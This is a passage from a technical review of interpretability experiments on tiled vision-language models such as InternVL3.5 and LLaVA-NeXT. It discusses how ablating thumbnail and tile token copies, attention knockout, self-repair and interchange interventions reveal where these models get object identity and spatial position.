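An experimenter can also leave a copy in place by accident, for example by using attribution scores to choose which tokens to remove. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues overwrote the 16 percent of InternVL3.5's tokens with the highest integrated gradients, the naming score fell by only 12.3 points. Overwriting the object's tokens in both views lowered the score by 50.1 points, even though there were fewer of them. In LLaVA-1.5, which has one view, the gap was narrower. Overwriting the top 8 percent of tokens lowered the score by 14.2 points in the 7B model and 16.1 in the 13B model. Overwriting the object's own tokens, also about 8 percent of the total, lowered it by 38.7 and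 33.9 points.

If the ranking left part of each copy intact, that would produce this difference, but so would other differences between the models. The paper doesn't report how the top-ranked tokens were divided between the views.

### Masking pixels and masking tokens

Covering an object in the original picture removes both copies, but a token mask removes only the tokens the experimenter selects. The mask is also applied after the encoder has already spread some information about the object to nearby tokens.

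| What the experimenter masks | Thumbnail copy | Tile copy | Traces of the object in other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the original picture | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Pixels of the thumbnail, before encoding | Gone | Intact | Gone from the thumbnail only |
| Tokens of the thumbnail copy | Gone | Intact | Remain in both views |
| Tokens of both copies | Gone | Gone | Remain in both views |

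The method in the second row is probably the cleanest way to remove one copy, and it also works for the tiles. It requires editing the preprocessed views instead of the original file.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, provide evidence of how much information spreads within a single view. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO photographs with one small target object covering roughly 2 to 4 percent of the picture. They kept only pictures in which the model identified the object in the original but failed once noise covered it. Then, using the original pictures, they replaced the object's tokens after the projector with the mean visual token from 50,000 ImageNet pictures, which is closer to the model's usual input than zeros would be.

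They tested the model in three ways: they asked it to describe the picture, asked whether the object was there, and asked specific questions, such as "What is on the bed?", about a separate set of 100 pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct identifications that the model lost.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes-or-no question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
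| Object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and one ring of neighbours (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and two rings (60) | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Random (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the object's tokens were replaced, the model left the object out of only a third of its descriptions. Also replacing the neighbouring tokens raised this to 72 percent, while replacing a similar number of random tokens had almost no effect. The encoder had probably already copied some of the object's information into the surrounding tokens, which would explain why the model could often still describe it. The noise test makes it unlikely that the model was guessing from the background.

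The exact percentages for LLaVA-1.5 in the table are uncertain because they may come from only a few dozen pictures. Neo and colleagues report a dataset of 4,318 pictures, but 33.33, 71.79 and 76.92 percent match 13, 28 and 30 out of 39, and the model's other object-token results on the first two tests are also multiples of 1/39. LLaVA-Phi, a second single-view model, had a similar rise on descriptions, from 47.5 to 82.9 percent.

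If an experimenter overwrites only the tile copy, the model still has the traces around it and the whole thumbnail copy. Even overwriting both copies can leave traces in both views. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues widened their joint mask by one token on every side, the naming score fell further, from 33.2 to 23.7 percent. Widening it by a second token lowered the score to 20.7 percent. Widening the mask in only one view lowered the score only a little further.

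For the 84-pixel object in the earlier LLaVA-NeXT example, adding one ring enlarges the tile mask from 36 to 64 tokens and the thumbnail mask from 9 to 25. A ring in the thumbnail covers twice as wide a strip of the picture as a ring in the tiles, so covering the same area in both views takes two rings in the tiles for each ring in the thumbnail.

### CircuitProbe and video frames

In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on models whose image versions normally tile. They tested image-trained and video-trained versions of LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision on questions about short videos. They replaced the tokens inside an object's bounding box with the average from 10,000 ImageNet pictures.

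In the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, replacing an object's own tokens, 354 on average, cut accuracy on open-ended questions by 82.7 percent, while replacing 900 random tokens cut it by 10.7 percent. Also replacing a margin two tokens wide around the object cut accuracy by 92.6 percent. The paper's results table gives 634 tokens for that larger drop. Its text gives 573, a number that appears only in the table for larger, 34-billion-parameter models, but the comparison with random tokens holds with either count.

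These inputs probably had no thumbnail. Zhang and colleagues calculate the number of visual tokens as frames times patches per frame, with no term for a second view, and they do not mention tiles or thumbnails when describing the input.

The same towel can appear in many frames of the video, though. LLaVA-OneVision normally uses 196 tokens per video frame, so at that setting a mask of 354 tokens must cover at least two frames. The experiment was therefore closer to ablating copies in multiple frames together than to removing one copy. Its large effect is compatible with the three premises, but the experiment doesn't test whether a thumbnail copy can replace a tile copy.

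The damage was smaller in the video-trained LLaVA-OneVision, where replacing the same object tokens cut open-ended accuracy by only 39.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues had selected questions that the model got wrong when they masked the crucial object. If they masked its pixels, the questions the model still answered correctly after the tokens were replaced would suggest that useful information had spread beyond the bounding box, as in Neo and colleagues' test.

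Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they used attention knockout instead of overwriting the object's tokens. They stopped the last position of the input, where the answer's first word forms, from attending to those tokens. Blocking this attention at every layer lowered the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy by about 32 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for overwriting.

This kind of attention knockout blocks only one route. The question's tokens can still attend to the object and pass the information on, and so can later visual tokens. Neo and colleagues found something similar in LLaVA-1.5, which kept 82 percent of its original performance under the equivalent block. In a tiled model, blocking the last position from attending to one copy leaves these indirect routes open, along with every route from the other copy.

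### Self-repair and overdetermination

Both copies are in the input before the language model processes it. Self-repair is a different kind of backup, in which later parts of a network change their behaviour after an ablation and make up for some of the damage.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a text-only model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than it had before the removal. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the drop in the answer's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability.

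Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the correct word's logit. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, later changes have repaired the other 0.3. They found that the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word.

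Perhaps 30 percent of the compensation came from normalisation, which rescales the model's internal vector to a standard size. Removing an attention head's output tends to shorten the vector, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains.

Attention can also compensate automatically when one copy is removed. Suppose a head gives 40 percent of its attention to a dog's thumbnail copy, 40 percent to the tile copy and 20 percent to everything else, and both copies carry the same signal for "dog". Attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking the thumbnail copy raises the tile copy's share from 40 to 67 percent. The total signal falls from 0.8 to 0.67, a loss of 17 percent instead of the 50 percent expected if the tile copy's share stayed the same. Overwriting the thumbnail tokens with average ones might produce less compensation, since the new tokens still receive some attention.

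An experimenter could test whether the model compensates for a missing thumbnail copy by changing how it reads the tile copy. They would record what each attention head takes from the tile copy in the intact model, then remove the thumbnail copy while holding those contributions fixed. If the model still answers correctly, the tile copy was already supplying enough. If it fails, the model had been relying on a change in how it reads the tile copy.

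In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this freezing step in a follow-up on self-repair in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its margin in favour of the right name was 2.57, and removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the name lowered it by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well lowered the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. With the main heads removed, freezing the heads that their method identified as backups sharply reduced the margin, which confirmed that those heads were doing the repair.

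Their method finds backups by measuring each head's effect with the main heads present, then with them removed, and looking for heads whose effect grows. Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model alone aren't always enough to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. The same comparison would work on visual tokens. In the sofa example, the effect of removing the tile copy grows from 0.03 to 0.80 once the thumbnail copy is gone. Running the test on every region of both views could also reveal backup information outside the object's outline.

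Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes, each enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the standard example of two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Neither throw made a difference, since the other rock would have broken the bottle anyway, yet it seems wrong to say that neither caused it. If one rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before the other can, the case is called preemption, and Mueller puts backup heads in this category. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the related point that unchanged behaviour after an ablation does not show that the ablated part had no role.

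Either pattern could explain the InternVL3.5 results. The model might always combine evidence from both copies, or it might rely on the thumbnail and use the tiles only when the thumbnail is missing. The four scores would be the same in both cases. Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among the components of large language models, where component effects are more often additive. A tiled model is a promising place to look for it, because preprocessing supplies the duplicate causes. Mueller recommends injecting signals as well as removing them, which for two copies means running the restoration test.

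Overdetermination can also make the result of a search for important tokens depend on the order in which they are removed. Suppose a program removes one group of tokens at a time and restores it only if the score falls by at least 0.1. In the sofa example, if the program removes the thumbnail copy first, the score falls by 0.05, so that copy stays out. Removing the tile copy then lowers the score by a further 0.80, so the program restores it and identifies the tiles as the source of the model's information about the animal. If the program removes the tile copy first, it identifies the thumbnail as the source instead.

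*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where automated searches can return sets of components that differ in structure but do the same job. For a tiled model, running the search in both orders would expose the problem.

### Other explanations for a small effect

A small effect from removing one copy isn't evidence of duplication by itself, because removing an object's tokens can also have little effect in a model with only one view. Liu, Li and colleagues found in *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) that replacing an object's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has no thumbnail, lowered accuracy on spatial relations by at most 1.32 points from 96.11.

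A model may get the answer from the wording of the question or from what it learned about the world from text. For example, it can say that a banana is yellow without using the image. It may also infer the answer from the rest of the scene, as when it guesses a keyboard from a desk and a monitor. Neo and colleagues' noise test and a similar one by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who painted plausible background over the object, are meant to exclude pictures where the model can answer in either of these ways. This makes the results easier to interpret but less typical, since a model can answer many everyday questions from context.

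Another possibility is that tokens far from the object hold information about it. In some encoders, a few background tokens have unusually large values and seem to store features of the whole picture. Researchers call them register tokens. Their importance varies between studies:

- In Neo and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5, replacing about three of them cost 5.1 percent of the identifications in descriptions, while five random tokens cost nothing.
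- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GeoLLaVA-8K*, repeated the test on satellite images with the same model family. Replacing 3.6 register tokens on average cost 18.1 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for five random ones and 34.9 percent for the object's own 26.5 tokens.
- In InternVL3.5, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found no loss from replacing them.

Information can also be spread over background tokens. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), swapping the tokens of two coloured squares did not reliably change the model's answer about their order unless the surrounding strips of background were swapped too.

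Three further ablations can distinguish these explanations in simple cases. The table shows the effect each explanation predicts if it alone applies.

| Why removing one copy has little effect | Tokens of both copies | Object's pixels in the original | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other copy is enough | Large | Large | Large |
| Other tokens hold the object's information | Small | Large | Large |
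| The rest of the scene gives the answer away | Small | Small | Large |
| The question's wording gives the answer away | Small | Small | Small |

Several of these causes often apply to the same real picture. A model might recognise a dog from its thumbnail copy, from traces around its tile copy and from the lead in its owner's hand. Ablating both copies together would then have a modest effect, even though the copies can replace each other. Widening the token masks one ring at a time would show how much the traces contribute, and painting out the lead would show how much the scene contributes.

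## Which copy a spatial question is answered from

"Is the cup left of the plate?" can be harder for a tiled model than "Is there a cup?", because the two objects may be in different tiles. Suppose a picture of 672 by 672 pixels contains a cup and a plate at the same height, each 84 pixels wide, with the cup's left edge at x = 168 and the plate's at x = 420. The border between the left and right tiles is at x = 336, so the cup is in the top-left tile and the plate is in the top-right one. The table gives the columns each object fills, counting from zero. The InternVL columns are for the picture enlarged to 896 by 896 pixels, as in the earlier example.

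| Grid | Cup | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, thumbnail (24 columns) | 6–8 | 15–17 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, object's own tile (24 columns) | 12–17 | 6–11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, full tile map (48 columns) | 12–17 | 30–35 |
| InternVL, thumbnail (16 columns) | 4–5 | 10–11 |
| InternVL, object's own tile (16 columns) | 8–11 | 4–7 |

The cup is further left in both thumbnails, but it is further right within its tile than the other object is within its own. A model that compared only the positions within tiles would answer "no".

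### Three routes to the answer

On the thumbnail route, the model finds both objects in the thumbnail and compares their positions in its single grid. This works only if the thumbnail copies are clear enough to identify. The model also has to recover rows and columns from a sequence of tokens, which language models can evidently do. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each visual token's row and column from its vector. Just after the projector, mainly the four corners of the image were easy to place. Accuracy then rose inside the language model, peaking around layer 12 or 13 in LLaVA-1.5 and at layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. They suggest that the corners help the model work out where each row ends. LLaVA-NeXT's thumbnail has the same 24 by 24 layout as LLaVA-1.5's only view, and neither has newline tokens, so the same mechanism could work there.

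When the model answers from the tile tokens, it combines which tile the object is in with the object's position inside that tile. LLaVA-NeXT makes this easier by arranging the tile tokens in rows that span the whole picture, but the position information from the encoder is still relative to each tile. If every tile has four recognisable corners, a two-by-two grid has 16 of them, and 12 are not corners of the picture.

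InternVL's tiles arrive one after another, with no newline tokens to indicate the shape of the grid. Suppose the plate is in the second of six tiles and the cup is in the third. In a grid three tiles wide, the cup's tile is to the right of the plate's. In a grid two tiles wide, the third tile starts a new row, so the cup's tile is to the left. The model would have to infer the grid's shape from how the tiles' contents fit together, or from the thumbnail.

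On the merging route, tokens in the later view incorporate information from the earlier one, and the question tokens then attend to the merged tokens. In InternVL, a thumbnail token for the blur in column 4 might incorporate information from the tiles that identifies it as a cup, combining the tile's detail with a position in the whole picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, a tile token showing the plate might incorporate information from the thumbnail that places the plate right of centre. Because the visual tokens come before the question, this merging can't depend on which objects the question mentions.

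Some evidence suggests that visual tokens exchange information. Yin (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, found that interactions among image tokens become more important in deeper layers, while shallow layers mainly pass information from the image to the instruction. Merging the two copies would require such interactions, but they could also occur within a single view. Merging also can't affect information that has already passed to the question tokens.

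### How token order affects an ablation

The causal mask lets information pass only from the earlier view to the later one, which is the tiles in LLaVA-NeXT and the thumbnail in InternVL. The effect of overwriting a copy therefore depends on the model and on the layer where it is overwritten.

| Copy overwritten | At the language model's input | At a middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, thumbnail | The tiles never receive its information | The tiles keep what they have absorbed |
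| LLaVA-NeXT, tiles | The thumbnail is unaffected | The thumbnail is unaffected |
| InternVL, tiles | The thumbnail never receives their information | The thumbnail keeps what it has absorbed |
| InternVL, thumbnail | The tiles are unaffected | The tiles are unaffected |

Suppose LLaVA-NeXT copies the plate's position from the thumbnail tokens to the tile tokens in its first ten layers, and the question tokens attend to the tile tokens at layer 18. Overwriting the thumbnail tokens at the input would make the answer less accurate, but overwriting them at layer 15 would not. An experimenter who tried only layer 15 would wrongly conclude that the thumbnail was irrelevant.

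A small effect at a middle layer doesn't prove that the views have merged, because the question tokens may already have attended to the thumbnail before layer 15. A more specific test would stop the later view from attending to the earlier one at every layer while letting the question tokens attend to both. If accuracy on left-right questions fell, the model would probably be relying on merged tokens. If accuracy didn't fall, either the model doesn't need merged tokens or it can answer another way when merging is blocked.

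### When the question reads the image

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used attention knockout to find the layers at which information moves from the image to the question. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has only one view. They used six types of question from GQA:

| Type | Example of what the question asks | Number of questions |
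|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | Whether a door is wood or metal | 1,000 |
| ChooseCat | Whether the striped piece of furniture is a bed or a door | 1,000 |
| ChooseRel | Whether a door is to the right or left of a bed | 964 |
| CompareAttr | What a bike and a dog have in common | 570 |
| LogicalObj | Whether any women or men are running | 991 |
| QueryAttr | Which part of the image a dog is in | 1,000 |

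ChooseRel is closest to the cup-and-plate question, while QueryAttr questions are about a single object's position in the picture. For each model, the researchers analysed only the questions it answered correctly. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the original answer. A result plotted at layer 10 therefore comes from blocking roughly layers 6 to 14.

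Blocking attention from the question to the image lowered the probability in two separate ranges of layers. Blocking it around layers 0 to 4 lowered the probability by about 60 percent on average across the six types. Blocking it around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21 percent in ChooseAttr, ChooseCat, ChooseRel and QueryAttr, and by less in the other two types. The two drops gradually merged as the windows widened, as expected when a single window covers both ranges.

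The position where the answer forms took little information directly from the image. Blocking its attention to the question lowered the answer's probability in the middle layers, by up to about 30 percent for ChooseAttr. Blocking its attention to the image had almost no effect, apart from a slight one in QueryAttr. For most questions, visual information therefore reaches the answer through the question's words.

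Zhang and colleagues next divided the image patches into those that overlap the bounding boxes of objects named in the question and the rest. Blocking the question's attention to the rest caused most of the early drop, while blocking its attention to the object patches caused most of the later one. They conclude that the model first adds general information about the image to the question's tokens, then details about the relevant objects. In ChooseRel, the words for the two options received little information from the object patches, so the model probably compares the objects' positions elsewhere in the question.

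These results suggest that if a tiled model followed the same schedule as LLaVA-1.5-13b, the later view would have to absorb the earlier one by around layer 10 for the merged tokens to contribute much. Yin's finding that image tokens interact more strongly in deeper layers makes such early merging less likely, though weak early interactions might be enough.

### The same knockouts in LLaVA-NeXT

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments on two models that use AnyRes, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7b and Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8b. They report the same sequence in both models, with general information from the image coming first, then information about the relevant objects, then transfer from the question to the answer. In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8b, blocking the whole image produced one drop instead of two. When they separated the object patches from the rest, the rest still dominated in the lower layers and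 the object patches mattered more in the layers that followed.

The discussion of these models doesn't give average drops, so the 60 and 21 percent figures apply only to LLaVA-1.5-13b. The drops can vary a good deal even without tiling. The early drop was smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7b, which has one view, than in the 13b model.

The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers mapped object boxes onto the two views, which makes the object results hard to interpret. In the cup-and-plate picture, the two objects have 18 thumbnail tokens and 72 tile tokens. If the researchers mapped the boxes only onto the thumbnail, the 72 tile tokens would count as "remaining patches", and the early drop could partly reflect information about the objects. If they mapped them only onto the tiles, the 18 thumbnail tokens would be miscounted in the same way. Only a mapping onto both views would separate the objects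 from the rest of the picture as cleanly as in LLaVA-1.5.

The results don't show which mapping the knockout used. If either copy were enough, blocking just one should have little effect, so a clear drop after blocking the object patches might mean that both copies were blocked. But blocking one copy would also cause a clear drop if the model relied mainly on that copy. Repeating the knockout separately for the thumbnail patches, the tile patches and both would resolve this.

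In a further experiment in the paper, the researchers deleted all image tokens from the last 20 of the 40 layers in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, another AnyRes model. This left accuracy intact on six question-answering datasets, so the model had apparently finished using both copies by the halfway point. Ablating either copy after that would have little effect, even if the answer had depended on it.

### Position in InternVL2

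Kaduri and colleagues found a similar division of labour in InternVL2-76B, which uses a thumbnail and tiles. They asked the model to describe 80 COCO photographs with and without attention knockout, and used an F1 score to compare the objects it named. The score combines the share of the original objects that the model still named under knockout with the share of objects named under knockout that were in the original description, and it equals 1 for a perfect match.

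When the generated words couldn't attend to the image at any layer, the score was 0.4. The output still included prominent objects and some basic spatial relations, because information from the image had already reached the words of the prompt. When the prompt couldn't attend to the image, the score was 0. With access to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, the model scored between 0.75 and 0.81.

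LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has no second copy of the image, showed the same general trends, so the pattern evidently doesn't require tiling. The knockouts blocked both views together, so they don't show whether InternVL2 gets positions from its thumbnail, its tiles or both.

The error margin in one attention test hints that the model answers from the thumbnail. The researchers checked whether attention from the words for an object peaked on or near that object in the picture. They allowed an error of 40 pixels, which they equate with one token, and accuracy reached almost 73 percent in the middle layers. The thumbnail has 16 columns, so each of its tokens covers exactly 40 pixels of width in a 640-pixel-wide photograph. With a grid three tiles wide, a tile token would cover only about 13. The attention maps may therefore use the thumbnail's grid, but the researchers don't say so, and the maps could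 instead combine both views at that resolution.

Among ten perception tasks, position also lost the most accuracy when Kaduri and colleagues compressed the image. They kept only the internal vectors for the prompt "describe the image" and the 5 percent of image tokens that received the most attention, then asked yes-or-no questions from MME. Accuracy on position fell from 80.0 to 68.3 percent, a drop only slightly larger than the one on landmarks. With the prompt's vectors alone, position accuracy was 53.3 percent, close to chance.

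Compression guided by a general prompt therefore seems to retain too little for precise questions about position. It kept highly attended tokens whether they came from the thumbnail or the tiles, so it would be useful to know how many came from the thumbnail and whether restoring more thumbnail tokens would recover the lost accuracy.

### Why attention is a poor guide to preference

Attention scores alone don't show which copy a model uses to answer a spatial question, because they may reflect a token's place in the sequence. In *Global Compression Commander*, Liu and colleagues examined the scores that FastV, the pruning method described earlier, takes from the language model's second layer. In LLaVA-NeXT, tokens later in the sequence received higher scores, even when the researchers reversed the order of the tiles. FastV kept more than three times as many tokens from later tiles as from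 earlier ones.

The same bias would make attention understate the thumbnail's importance in LLaVA-NeXT, where the thumbnail comes first, and overstate it in InternVL, where it comes last. A researcher could then conclude that LLaVA-NeXT relies more on the tiles and InternVL relies more on the thumbnail, even if both models used the two views equally. The bias could also be weaker or absent in other layers and models, so a correction would have to be measured separately for each.

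A model that attends more to later tokens might also rely on them more. InternVL might then depend on its thumbnail because it comes last rather than because it shows the whole picture. The reversal experiment moved only the tiles, so it doesn't show what happens when the thumbnail moves.

### Locating objects in InternVL3.5

Ablation gives more direct evidence about InternVL3.5-8B, which receives both the thumbnail and the tiles. In addition to the object-naming task described earlier, Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked the model for the coordinates of a box around one object. They also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, which receive only one copy of the image.

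Each box's score is the area of its overlap with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The final score is the share of boxes that pass a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the results of overwriting the object's tokens at the language model's input.

| Object tokens overwritten | Box score (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | – |
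| Thumbnail copy | 36.2 | 36.4 |
| Tile copy | 62.9 | 9.7 |
| Both | 11.3 | 61.4 |

On a scale from 0 with neither copy to 1 with both, the model scores 0.84 for drawing boxes around objects with the thumbnail copy alone and 0.41 with the tile copy alone. For naming objects, it scores 0.87 and 0.81. The tile copy is nearly as good as the thumbnail copy for naming an object but much worse for drawing a box around it. The interaction is −0.25 for boxes and −0.68 for naming, so the copies overlap much less when the model has to report a location.

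This is the strongest evidence that the thumbnail matters more for location, but predicting a box takes more precision than judging left from right. If every box passed the 0.5 threshold and failed the other two, the score would be 33.3. The 36.2 that remained without the thumbnail copy could therefore come from boxes that are roughly in the right place, which would usually be enough to tell whether a cup is left of a plate.

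The score seems to depend especially on the object's outline. When the researchers overwrote only the interior object tokens in the thumbnail and left the outermost ring intact, the score fell by just 0.1 points. A left-right question may need only the object's rough centre, which the tile copy could also supply.

The effect of removing a copy also depended on object size. For small objects, removing the thumbnail copy lowered the box score by 64.8 percent, and removing the tile copy lowered it by 54.3 percent. For large objects, removing the thumbnail copy lowered the score by 26.1 percent, while removing the tile copy raised it by up to 6.5 percent.

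The two losses for small objects add up to more than 100 percent. If ablation only makes boxes worse, some of the same part of the score must be lost whichever copy is removed, so the model needed both copies for it. The small-object result supports Schaumlöffel and colleagues' description of the views as synergistic better than the overall averages do.

The group of small objects contains boxes smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, but the researchers had already excluded objects covering less than 0.4 percent of the picture. In a standard COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, that minimum is 1,229 pixels, more than the 1,024 pixels in a 32-pixel square. The small objects must therefore come from smaller photographs, and there may be few of them.

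Another experiment shows that the arrangement of tokens matters more in InternVL3.5 than in the single-view models. Shuffling the tokens within each object lowered InternVL3.5's box score from 72.6 to 37.7, but lowered the LLaVA models' scores by at most 1.8 points. Object naming was almost unaffected in all three models. Schaumlöffel and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the model uses object tokens to mark out an area, and that the tokens' arrangement matters little. This interpretation fits LLaVA-1.5 well but doesn't explain InternVL3.5's large drop.

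Tiling could partly explain why InternVL3.5 is sensitive to the shuffle. If the shuffle moved tokens between an object's thumbnail and tile copies, or between its parts in different tiles, it also mixed tokens from different grids. The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether this happened. Shuffling each copy separately would show whether the model is sensitive to the order within one view or to mixing the two views.

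### From boxes to left and right

A model may not need to draw an accurate bounding box to answer a spatial question. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu and colleagues) compared how LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B draw boxes with how they judge spatial relations, though none of these models has a thumbnail and tiles. Each of the 614 photographs contained two objects, and the model chose one of four descriptions of their relation.

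The LLaVA models judged only 24.8 and 40.2 percent of the relations correctly, and guessing would give about 25 percent, so their small changes after ablation are weak evidence about spatial reasoning. In Qwen2.5-VL, overwriting an object's tokens hardly affected relations, but overwriting the tokens of the object the model was asked to locate lowered its box score for that object from 84.5 to 19.6. Overwriting an object's tokens together with one ring of surrounding tokens lowered accuracy on relations by 6.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the same number of random tokens.

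Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a coarse layout of the objects but not their exact boundaries. Qwen2.5-VL did the task without a thumbnail, so a second view isn't necessary, although a thumbnail would be a natural source for that layout.

The photographs may also make the task easier after an ablation. If the photographer centred the pair, a plate on the right suggests that the other object is on the left, even when that object's tokens are missing. The researchers overwrote one object at a time, which leaves this clue in place. An experiment on a tiled model should ablate both objects within a view, or use pictures in which one object's position doesn't predict the other's.

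Attention knockout gave a different result from removing the object's tokens at the input. Of the knockouts, blocking the text from attending to the object tokens at every layer hurt both box drawing and relation questions most. Knockouts limited to four layers at a time hurt box drawing most in layers 16 to 23 of Qwen2.5-VL, while relation questions also depended on several earlier groups of layers. The model's preferred answer to the relation question became clear only after layer 19, though token positions were easiest to decode at layer 10.

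Visual information can move between positions during this gap, before the answer forms. In a tiled model, information from the thumbnail and the tiles could merge as it moves, so measuring each view's contribution at only one layer could be misleading.

### A fixed preference, a choice or different heads

A tiled model might always prefer one view, choose according to the task and object, or read different views with different attention heads. The InternVL3.5 results rule out the simplest fixed preference, reading only the thumbnail. When the thumbnail copy was overwritten, the model still named most of the objects it could name with both copies intact.

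These results don't rule out the possibility that InternVL3.5 always uses the thumbnail first and falls back on the tiles when the thumbnail fails. That fallback could work well for names and poorly for exact boxes, which would produce the same difference between the two tasks. The difference could also appear if the model used the best view for each task.

The effect of object size is similarly ambiguous. It could arise because object size affects which copy is more informative, even if the model reads the two views the same way for small and large objects.

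Different attention heads could plausibly use different views, too. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran each model on a picture with an object removed, then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on the original picture. In InternVL3.5, the heads that best restored the answer were mostly in layers 16 to 22. Only one head ranked in the top ten for both naming and locating objects. In Qwen2.5-VL, Liu and colleagues found that two heads ranked in the top ten for both locating objects and judging relations.

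The small overlap shows that different tasks can use different heads, but Qwen2.5-VL has only one copy of the image, and the InternVL3.5 experiment didn't test its two copies separately. Removing an object from the original picture removes it from both the thumbnail and the tiles, so a head that restores the answer could have used information from either. An experimenter could find out which by blocking each important head's attention to one copy at a time. If some heads failed only without the thumbnail and others only without the tiles, that would be evidence that different heads use different copies.

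The three explanations can be true together. A model could have separate heads for each view, rely more on one set for a given task, and still use the other as a backup. An experiment should therefore measure how much each explanation contributes.

Ablating the cup and plate separately would help identify the route. An experimenter could leave the cup only in the thumbnail and the plate only in the tiles, then swap them. The model could not then compare the two objects within either view. If it still answered more accurately than one object's position allows, it could evidently combine locations across views. Failure would be less informative, because the model has probably never seen such an input. Giving the two views conflicting positions, as interchange interventions do, would test which view the model follows when both objects are present.

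Testing both model families would also distinguish reliance on the overview from reliance on later tokens. If overwriting the thumbnail copies harmed left-right answers more than overwriting the tile copies in both LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL, token order would be an unlikely explanation. If LLaVA-NeXT relied more on its tiles and InternVL more on its thumbnail, token order would be a more likely explanation, though differences in training and tile size could still contribute.

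## Tests that put different content in the two views

In the ablations described earlier, InternVL3.5 could usually name an object from either the thumbnail or the tiles alone. Those results don't show which view its answer would follow if the two disagreed. A model could answer perfectly with either view missing and still answer from the thumbnail whenever they conflict. Giving the two views different content tests which one determines the answer.

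### Use and preference

In research on image classifiers, these two tests have pointed to opposite conclusions. When researchers combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, convolutional networks often classified the image by its texture. When others suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary pictures, suppressing shape reduced accuracy more, which suggested that the networks relied more on shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish cue preference, which the first kind of test measures, from feature reliance, which the second measures.

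Both methods have weaknesses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises conflict tests for forcing a choice between two cues and confusing the more salient cue with the one the network depends on. Jiang and colleagues object that the suppression tests did not remove equal amounts of useful information. When they compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with distortion, which suppresses shape, at similar estimated losses of information, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring. Ablations of the two copies have the same problem, because a small object's thumbnail copy usually contains less information than its tile copy.

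*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives a simple preference score for shape and texture. For two views it becomes:

thumbnail preference = N_thumbnail / (N_thumbnail + N_tiles)

The two counts are the number of answers that match the thumbnail and the number that match the tiles. If 60 of 100 answers match the thumbnail, 20 match the tiles and 20 match neither, the score is 60/80, or 0.75. The formula ignores the answers that match neither view, so a study should report them separately. On a left-right question, every valid answer matches one view, and a model that ignores the picture scores about 0.5. A third possible answer makes guessing easier to spot, because some guesses will match neither view.

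### Moving activations between runs

An interchange intervention runs the model on two inputs, an original x and a counterfactual x′. The experimenter then repeats the run on x, but replaces chosen internal vectors h with the ones from x′:

ŷ = f(x; h ← h(x′))

The rest of the computation proceeds normally. If the answer changes to the one expected from the moved vectors, the model was using information in them. This test is more specific than an ablation, where any kind of damage can produce a wrong answer.

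In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026), Cui, Prakash and colleagues applied the technique to spatial questions. They tested Qwen2-VL-2B and 7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. Their simplest pictures showed three coloured squares, equally spaced in a row or column, and the model had to name the colour of the square on a given side of the middle one. Other sets used coloured shapes, everyday objects and composites of photographs. Each result was an average over 100 pairs of pictures for which the model had answered correctly, or 50 pairs for Pixtral, which got only 55 percent of the questions about squares right.

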